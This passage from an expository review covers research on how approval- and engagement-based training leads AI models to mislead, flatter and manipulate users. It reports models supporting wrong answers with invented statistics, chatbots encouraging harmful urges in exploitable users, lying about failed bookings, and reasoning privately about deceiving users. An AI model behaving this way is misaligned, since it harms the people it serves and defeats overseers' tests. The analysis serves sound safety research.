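The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The judges spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the untrained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests but failed on harder cases. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

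The evidence from the reading task is in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to under 500 tokens. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it, so training could mainly reward persuasive arguments. When they reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers.

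They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and full stories for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on details beyond the missing text. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgments. Missing text also affects the programming task, though less severely, since the code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases.

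In a reply included in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that withholding the story was meant to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long documents. Some supervisors surely do lack the time, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the shortened stories.

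The experiment is still decent evidence for the second row of the headphones table. When a reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can make wrong answers more convincing, and people in a hurry will accept more of them. The experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens when raters are well informed, and Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests that good information can reverse the result.

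### Flattery in preference data

Raters can also prefer an answer simply because it agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues work out when training amplifies that preference. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. Let m1 be the average of e^(r/β) over the responses that agree, and m0 the same average over the responses that correct the user. Under a KL penalty, the best policy changes the probability of agreement by

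p(1 − p)(m1 − m0) / (p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0).

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m1 is larger than m0. Suppose every agreeing response scores half a point higher than every correction, and β = 0.5. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training will agree about 40% of the time afterward. A model that started at 1% will end at 2.7%, so training changes little if the model rarely agreed to begin with. The exponential also gives great weight to very high scores, so with a light penalty, a few agreeing responses with such scores can outweigh a better average score for corrections.

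To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed with the user got the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made the model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

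Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker bias in the human comparisons themselves. Across all kinds of claims, the gap in favor of agreeable responses was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of crowdworker comparisons, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The gap was often largest where the user was right and a good answer should agree. They take this as evidence against the broad theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They add that a model could still learn from such data that agreement is generally rewarded, but they did not train a model to test this.

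Training on behavior instead of approval wouldn't necessarily discourage flattery, because people also say they would come back for it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that participants who had used a sycophantic model rated its responses higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again than participants who had used a less sycophantic one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had been discussing. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual return visits, but training on either ratings or return visits would probably reward the same flattery.

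### Is behavior the more honest signal?

The usual defense of behavioral rewards is revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. A purchase requires money and a long session takes up an evening, while giving a verdict requires neither. People also describe themselves generously. Someone may give documentaries five stars but watch cooking contests every night, and a service that relied on the ratings would recommend films that person doesn't want to watch. Behavioral data also covers nearly everyone, whereas feedback buttons can go almost unused. It can also seem arrogant to overrule adults' choices because a hired rater thinks something else would be better for them.

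I this were all there was to it, clicks would be a fine reward.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, object that people often choose things they don't want. Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right response.

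They model the user of a feed as two decision-makers. The impulsive one goes straight on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting, which happens with probability p. The reflective one gets to decide only when the impulsive one doesn't. After each item, the reflective one stays interested with probability q. An item is worth v on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and every item costs the user 1, the value of whatever else they could be doing. For a user who visits at all, the expected session length T and the expected net benefit S are

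T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the items the user still wants to see. The second covers the items the user keeps watching on impulse, which lengthen the session and leave the user worse off.

Suppose v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0, so that the average session has five items and a net benefit of 5. The platform then changes its content, and sessions grow to nine items. If the new content holds the user's interest longer (q = 8/9), the benefit rises to 9. If it is only more tempting (p = 0.8), the benefit falls to 1. An A/B test that measured session length would show the same gain in both cases. As p rises toward 5/6, sessions grow to almost ten items. Above 5/6, a visit does the user more harm than good, and the user, who can foresee this, quits, so session length drops to zero.

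The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, and it fails because it sees only what they do, not because it is greedy. It also doesn't deceive anyone, since the guest knows what chips are. But this kind of temptation bypasses a person's judgment, and a reward for engagement favors it whether or not the developers intend that.

The objection has limits. In the model, the reflective side's preferences count as the person's real ones, which is plausible for chips but less obvious for a silly video at the end of a hard day. Tempting content can also be better content, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and benefit can then rise together up to a point. Approval isn't always reflective either. Tapping a heart takes a second, and Kleinberg and colleagues count likes among the behavioral signals that platforms optimize. A considered answer about last week's use is much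 closer to what the reflective side would say.

Perhaps users could correct the algorithm themselves by refusing what they know they will regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes what that would require. In one example, a music service recommends whatever gets more listening. A user at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and keep them listening for longer. Skipping the singer teaches the service to play calm music, but the user gives up some enjoyment with each skip.

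When other users' habits push the service strongly toward the singer, skipping benefits only users who plan more than b/(b − a) interactions ahead, where b is the value of calm music to the user and a is the value of the singer. If b is 10 and a is 8, the threshold is five interactions. If a is 9, it is ten. Less patient users go along with the recommendations, and the service keeps making them.

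A button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press makes this easier. Suppose the values are 10 and 8, the singer holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music does, and the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1 from the user's payoff. The user then has to plan only 3.5 interactions ahead instead of five. Pressing the button is in effect a small judgment by the user in a system that otherwise learns from behavior. But Shirali's model assumes that users know what each option is worth to them, so it covers temptation but not deception. A customer who falsely believes that only two pairs of headphones are left has no reason to press the button.

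## When changing the person pays off later

A shop's assistant may meet a customer only once, so it can earn reward only by influencing what that customer does now. A companion chatbot or a video feed deals with the same people for months, so it can also earn reward by changing them to be easier to please or keep engaged later. Training favors such changes only if its horizon, the number of future steps whose reward it counts, is long enough to include the later reward. It also matters whether the person judges the system by the standards they held before the change or by those they hold after it.

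### Reward functions that change

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that what a person wants stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. At each step, the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes everything that affects how they evaluate the system, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward function R_θ(a) gives the score a person in state θ would give the system's action a. The action may also change the person's state, and with it the scores they would give. Since θ includes beliefs, a customer who believes a lie about the stock gets a new reward function in this model, even if they still want the same things from headphones.

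People in one state can also have views about how the system should treat them in another. Someone who is sober may not want friends to hand over the car keys later in the evening, whatever they say then. When the states disagree, the instruction to maximize reward is ambiguous. Over a horizon of H steps, it could mean any of these totals:

real-time reward = sum of R_θt(a_t)

final reward = sum of R_θH(a_t)

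initial reward = sum of R_θ0(a_t)

Here a_t is the action at step t, and t runs from 0 to H − 1. With real-time reward, the person judges each step in their state at that step. With final reward, they judge all the steps afterwards, in their final state. With initial reward, they judge all the steps as they would have at the start.

A recommender trained on clicks comes closest to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward, because a rater judges a response after reading all of it, when it may already have changed them. Developers would get something like initial reward if they asked a person once what they wanted, then trained an assistant to satisfy those wishes over long simulated conversations.

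These matches are loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because a real reward model combines the judgments of many people in many states. They also don't exactly follow the division between approval and behavior. For example, a system that maximized the total of a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings after every message would be maximizing real-time reward, even though each rating is a judgment of an output.

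### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and one step of being left alone turns him back. Ordinary Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

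Suppose the system shows Bob the material at every step. Its real-time reward is −100 for the first step, which ordinary Bob judges, and 100 for every step after that. Doing nothing earns 10 a step. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the best policy for a horizon of three or more steps is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Over ten steps, influence earns 800 and doing nothing earns 100.

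| Who judges each step | Leave Bob alone, 1 step | Show the material, 1 step | Leave Bob alone, 3 steps | Show the material, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: Bob as he is at that step | 10 | −100 | 30 | 100 |
| Final: Bob as he ends up | 10 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| Initial: Bob, who starts out ordinary | 10 | −100 | 30 | −300 |
| Initial: Bob, who starts out as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 | −300 | 300 |

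The score Bob would have to give the first exposure to avoid being turned into a conspiracy theorist depends on the horizon. Leaving him alone is the best policy over 100 steps only if he scores that exposure below −8,900, and over 1,000 steps only if he scores it below −89,900. A defender of real-time reward could say that −100 must be the wrong score, and that Bob should give a much lower one if he really doesn't want to change. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If ordinary Bob may inflate his scores to get his way, so may the conspiracy theorist, and each would keep raising the size of his scores to outweigh the other's. Bob couldn't do this through a log of clicks, because it can't record how strongly he objects.

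Adding up scores from different states also assumes that the scores share a scale. Suppose someone in their ordinary state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and in the influenced state gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward favors influencing them because every score is higher in the influenced state, even though in both states they prefer to be left alone. Similarly, if lonely people write more messages whatever a chatbot does, a chatbot rewarded for messages has an incentive to make its users lonelier.

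It may sometimes be right for a system to change a person. In another example, with the same scores as Bob's, Diana is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she feels energized and wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, although some would find the nudge paternalistic. No rule based only on the scores can do both, because the scores are identical.

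### When influence is bound to pay

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. The environment is finite and has no chance events, and the person has two possible reward functions. One particular action in a situation the system can reach permanently switches the person from the first to the second. Suppose that after the switch some policy gets a higher long-run average reward per step than any policy that never makes the switch. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy makes the switch.

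This is because the switch loses a fixed number of points, while the gain keeps accumulating. If changing someone loses 1,000 points and then brings in 2 extra points a step, the system recovers the loss after 500 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is the same. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may never find, since a learner has to try influencing the person and then receive enough of the later gain to link it to the influence.

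How often a change in people raises the reward depends on how people change. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) study users whose tastes drift toward things they already mildly like. They represent a user's tastes and each item as arrows of equal length, and measure the user's affinity for an item by the cosine of the angle between the two, so that 1 is a perfect match. If a recommender shows the same item over and over, the affinity c_t after t steps satisfies

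1/c_t² = 1 + (1 + η)^(−2t) · (1/c_0² − 1),

where η is how sensitive the user is to each recommendation. With η = 0.1 and a lukewarm starting affinity of 0.2, the affinity reaches 0.47 after 10 steps, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. This recommender hardly needs to find out what the user likes. It can pick almost anything that the user doesn't dislike and wait for the user to adapt. For that reason, Dean and Morgenstern consider stable preferences as an alternative goal. Their model leaves out boredom, which pushes in the opposite direction, so real users would probably be less accommodating.

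### Asking afterwards, or asking once at the start

The table shows that final reward favors converting Bob even at a horizon of one step, by 100 to 10. It counts only Bob's opinion after the material has converted him, so ordinary Bob's objection is left out of the total. Final reward is appealing because people often judge better with hindsight, and a later judgment can reveal that a customer regrets a purchase. But it can't reveal a problem if the change in the person also removes the regret.

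In a more ordinary example from the paper, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that has learned to maximize her future satisfaction may soothe her worries about her health instead of reminding her of them, because soothing them leaves her more satisfied. Alice then eats badly and feels fine about it. She would sincerely rate the assistant well, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

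In ordinary RLHF, a response can change the rater before they judge it, and the change only has to last until they choose. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery, an authoritative tone and hidden information can all work this way. They admit that treating every word of a response as a step that may shift the reader stretches the idea of changing preferences. Even so, the example shows that training on approval can also reward changing the person. This doesn't require a long horizon, since flattery of the kind the GPT-4o update produced can win a thumbs-up in a single reply.

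Judging in hindsight does help when the influence leaves people disappointed. In the paper's clickbait example, a reader who has seen too many misleading headlines becomes disillusioned and prefers ordinary news. Ordinary news then scores higher under final reward, because the disillusioned reader would rate the clickbait lower.

Initial reward avoids this problem for ordinary Bob, because nothing the system does to him can change the scores it is trying to earn. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his wishes, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. If he recovered, the system would convert him again over his objections, because it still scores outcomes by his earlier wishes. Fitting a new reward model every few months wouldn't necessarily help, since Bob would ask for the same material each time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They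 describe a milder case in which a therapy chatbot learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and goes on encouraging them after the point where he might have questioned them.

An assistant that optimizes for initial reward, which reflects a person's original wishes, can even change the person so that they no longer hold those wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and his real-time score is −10 at every step. An assistant that serves his original ambition gets him to become a poet and then keeps encouraging him to write. None of the eight objectives the paper compares, including several meant to limit influence, avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution.

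### Short horizons and clickbait

When influencing a person increases later reward, the simplest precaution is to train the system only on immediate reward. A system trained on reward over ten steps can't learn a form of influence that takes twenty. And if influence lowers reward at first, as with Bob under real-time reward, a short horizon may end before later gains make up for the loss.

But some influence brings immediate reward. Suppose an honest headline gets 2 clicks per visit and a misleading one gets 3, but a reader who has been misled trusts the site less and clicks only once on each later visit. With a horizon of one visit, the misleading headline scores higher. Over ten visits, honest headlines get 20 clicks and misleading ones get 3 + 9 = 12, because the longer horizon counts the later clicks lost to distrust. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's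 motivations for trying longer horizons.

Even with the longer horizon, the best plan over exactly ten visits is nine honest headlines and then a misleading one, for a total of 21 clicks, because no visits remain for the lost trust to affect. A system that looked ten visits ahead each time, rather than counting down to a fixed end, would keep putting off the misleading headline and never use it.

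A longer horizon also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile. Building a compulsive habit takes many visits, so a recommender that looks one visit ahead has no incentive to do it. One that looks far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may have that incentive, so there may be no single horizon that prevents both. Even for one kind of influence, the incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence is the better policy only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence people.

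A recommender can also end up optimizing over a longer horizon than its design suggests. In 2016 YouTube was choosing videos by their predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Such a system makes one choice at a time and does no planning, but its predictions include the watch time that tends to follow each choice. Developers repeatedly deploy the system, record new sessions and update the predictions. Each update estimates how well choices turn out under the current system, and the next version picks the choices with the best estimates. This is how policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, works. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions, the repeated updates would arrive at the same policy as long-horizon training. Real predictions are noisy, audiences change, and companies filter and rearrange the results, so nobody knows how close actual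 recommenders come to that policy.

Behavioral rewards are more prone to this problem than approval ratings, at least as companies usually collect them. A rater judges one response, while session length and thirty-day retention measure behavior over hours or weeks. A developer who picks such a metric has chosen a long time horizon, even if the training algorithm optimizes only the next reply.

### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

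A company that trains every model only on its immediate results may still reintroduce long-term incentives when it decides which model to keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this on small learners. They start with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict, for instance by driving away users with unusual tastes. The second incentive stays hidden from a short-sighted learner because the benefit arrives after the step on which it is scored.

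To see what could reveal it, they added an outer loop, a second process that compares whole learners and keeps the better ones. They mostly used population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trains only on its immediate results. But a learner that happened to improve its own environment earlier now gets better results, so the procedure copies it.

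Two deliberately simple tests make the long-term incentive easy to recognize. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number isn't random at the next step and is trivial to predict. The learner has to accept at least 0.25 of extra squared error now to get an easier task later.

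The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent is trained to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. Despite its name, cooperation is the behavior the designers did not intend in this test, because it represents investing in a change to the environment.

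The learners in these experiments almost never pursued the hidden incentive without the outer loop, but often did with it, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. Large populations contain more outliers that happen to invest in the future, and frequent selection gives the procedure more chances to copy them. The agents also learned to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, replacing population-based training with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that scored learners on several steps at once.

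Population-based training had this effect even when it selected after every step, which a longer horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues think the cause is a correlation: an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be in the favorable row of the table, which makes cooperation look better than it is. The same correlation affected a simple learning method with no outer loop. That method settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, from a starting point the researchers had chosen to make this possible.

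### The news simulation

The third experiment is a simulated news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts what the user will click and puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Showing a topic to a type of user always increases that type's interest in it. The more users like the top article, the more likely they are to return. The audience therefore changes whatever the recommender does, and the experiment measured whether selection makes the change larger.

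Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selecting the learners for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, the learners became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

More accurate recommenders might change people more for reasons unrelated to the hidden incentive, so the experiment also compared learners with the same accuracy. The selected learners changed their users more than the others did only when accuracy was above 60%, and below that they changed them less. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before selection can favor changing users as a way to raise its score. The result also depended on the simulation's settings, and held when the starting audience was evenly mixed and the mix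 of users changed faster than their interests. The experiment shows that selection can increase the pressure to change an audience, but it can't show how large the effect would be on a real site.

The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the first no longer improves its own ranking by doing this. In the two simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to its level without an outer loop, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

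In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far the audience changed under selection. Without selection, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues believe it doesn't suit this setting because the copies' audiences start out identical but drift apart, so what works on one audience may fail on another.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

A company that chooses model versions by A/B test is also running something like an outer loop, although this is an analogy that Krueger and colleagues don't make. With Meta's AI characters, for instance, the week-long A/B test measures whether Monday's conversation makes someone more likely to come back on Friday, which the annotators' comparisons don't measure.

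Suppose a new version gives slightly worse replies, which lower engagement by 2 percentage points every day. It also builds a habit, which adds nothing on the first day, 1 point on the second, 2 on the third and so on. The net effect goes from −2 points on the first day to +4 on the seventh. This version would lose a three-day test, tie in a five-day test, and win a week-long test by an average of 1 point a day. The length of the test therefore determines how many of the habit's later effects count when choosing a version, even though nobody trained the model to form habits.

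The pressure from A/B tests is probably much weaker than in the experiments. Population-based training repeatedly compared up to 1,000 learners, whereas Meta's team produced 15 versions in all. With so few candidates, a version that changes people profitably has to turn up more or less by luck. Its effect on users also has to appear during the test and be large enough to distinguish from noise. But the pressure can build up if each new version starts from the last winner or learns from that winner's conversations.

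Context swapping would be hard to apply to tests of return visits. It would move users between versions every day, so that a habit built by one version also raised the other versions' scores. But these tests normally keep each person on the same version throughout, because otherwise the company couldn't tell which version had brought them back.

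## What language models learned when trained on user responses

Williams and colleagues tested on chatbots whether ordinary training finds the best possible policy, a question that a proof about that policy leaves open. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users to gamble, steal and take drugs if they seemed to want encouragement.

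### Training on simulated ratings

The experiment used language models in place of real users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening scenes, each with a user and a first message, so the chatbot never saw the same scene twice. After the chatbot replied, another model took the user's point of view and rated the reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and dropped the rest. They trained the chatbot on the labeled conversations, collected new ones with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

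Their training method was Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Ordinary RLHF needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, but KTO can learn from single responses labeled good or bad, which is what feedback buttons produce. For a response y, let

d = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are again the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model write y. KTO increases sigmoid(d − z) for good responses and sigmoid(z − d) for bad ones, where z reflects how far the model has moved on average. Williams and colleagues mostly used β = 0.1. If z is 0, making a good response ten times as likely then raises its term from 0.50 to 0.56. Making it a million times as likely raises the term only to 0.80, so there is less and less to gain from pushing the same response further.

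KTO can only strengthen what the chatbot already writes, and the original chatbot behaved well almost everywhere. Small differences between its ordinary replies were apparently enough for training to start moving it toward tricks.

| Setting | The user's situation | What raises the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful urge and wants support for it | Encouragement | To encourage the urge and leave out its costs |
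| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having done it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Reveals a political view in the question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

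In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and adds, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

In the therapy, booking and political settings, the reward is simulated approval, because the user rates the reply they have just read. Only the action-advice setting comes close to rewarding behavior. There, another model estimates the probability that the user takes the harmful action, and the simulation uses that probability to determine at random whether they do. Users who take the action have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The reward is still a rating, but the chatbot can raise it by changing what the user does.

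Training greatly increased the share of simulated users who went ahead with a harmful choice. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup is unrealistic, since harmful choices don't reliably leave people happier. The result still shows how a chatbot can influence people. It often did so just by omitting true information, so a filter for false statements would catch little.

The problem wasn't specific to Llama, as three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The habits also spread between tasks. A model trained only on action advice learned to lie consistently about bookings. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbots were not much more harmful than with one or two. They blame their training method. The experiment therefore tests whether models exploit people for immediate reward, but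 provides little evidence about slower changes in a person that a model could be rewarded for causing over a longer horizon.

### When two users in a hundred are exploitable

One objection to the therapy setting is that most people who ask for help with gambling don't want a chatbot to encourage their gambling, and many would give a higher rating to an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of users. Those whose background notes implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rated encouragement highly, while those whose notes implied that they made their own decisions rated it poorly.

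Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The arithmetic explains why a small minority is enough. If V is the average reward from exploitable users and O the average reward from everyone else, the total is

0.02 · V + 0.98 · O.

A chatbot that can tell exploitable users from others can raise the exploitable users' ratings without lowering anyone else's, so the reply that exploitable users rate highest is its best reply to them whether they make up 2% of users or 50%. If the chatbot can't tell them apart, their share matters. Suppose encouragement raises an exploitable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 1. Encouraging everybody then raises the average rating only if more than a quarter of users are exploitable.

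Training on the extremes may have helped the model learn from a small group of users, who might otherwise have provided too few examples. If the researchers chose the top sixteenth of conversations across all users, and exploitable users gave the highest ratings, then their 2% of conversations could have supplied up to about a third of the good examples.

The chatbot learned to target exploitable users even when the notes didn't label them with a word like "gullible." In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers replaced the notes on character with a favorite color, red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as "gullible." Williams and colleagues suggest that the word may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

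The researchers also removed the differences from the opening scenes, so the chatbot could identify exploitable users only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Any cue that correlates with how people respond can work, even if it has no meaning in itself. Companies' logs contain many potential cues, such as purchase history or the time of day someone writes.

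### Safety data and filters

Two precautions seem natural: continuing to train the model on examples of good behavior, or removing bad conversations before the model learns from them.

To reduce harmful behavior, Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two public collections of safety comparisons into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the behavior in the therapy setting. This may be because general examples of harmless answers don't contradict the lesson that this particular kind of user likes encouragement.

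The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations in the training data. They tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that trained on vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the more promising ones didn't add up when they were combined.

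The filter failed in different ways in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training only on the borderline cases that passed. This probably happened because the most validating of those conversations had the highest ratings, so each round of training made the chatbot slightly more validating. In action advice and booking, the judge often failed to detect the harm.

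In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned another form of manipulation. It steered people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let these conversations through, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's error and that hiding the error was deception.

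The subtler behavior is arguably worse, because a traveler who decides to stay at home never learns that the tool failed. Someone with a false confirmation finds out at the airport at the latest, and can complain.

### Tests that miss the change

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that come with hints about what the user believes. In another, it gives feedback on work that the user claims to like or dislike. The toxicity test has the model complete 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model.

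Models trained with extra safety data sometimes scored better on tests than the original model but still gave harmful therapy advice. The tests include no users like the exploitable ones, so they don't trigger the behavior. A company that relied on them could conclude that its precautions had worked. A judge model given conversations like those from training can detect the more blatant cases, but it misses many of the subtle ones, and only the developer has those conversations.

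The researchers also let one model write private reasoning before it answered, although training hadn't included this step. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes included plans to deceive them for their own benefit. This looks like evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, but it is weak because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

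### Competing for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used simulated choices instead of ratings to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people picked the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for, or the post they would "like."

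GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model being trained learned to imitate the versions that most of the audience chose. In the other, text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

Each purchase here is only a language model's statement of what a character would buy, and no money is spent. So although purchases and votes are actions rather than judgments like "likes", the reward is closer to a stated intention than to a record of real sales.

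El and Zou then had GPT-4o check texts about 1,024 new items for each task. The table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen: before | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: before | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
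| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: "disinformation" | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: "disinformation" | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's rate on the same test fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts also became more popular with the audience.

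"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o found a number in the text that was missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The check would also flag a correct number that the model had learned elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim without a number.

The abstract pairs gains and harms from different models, except in its social media figures, which come from a single model. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. For the elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

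| Model and method | Gain in the audience's choices | Rise in flagged texts |
|---|---|---|
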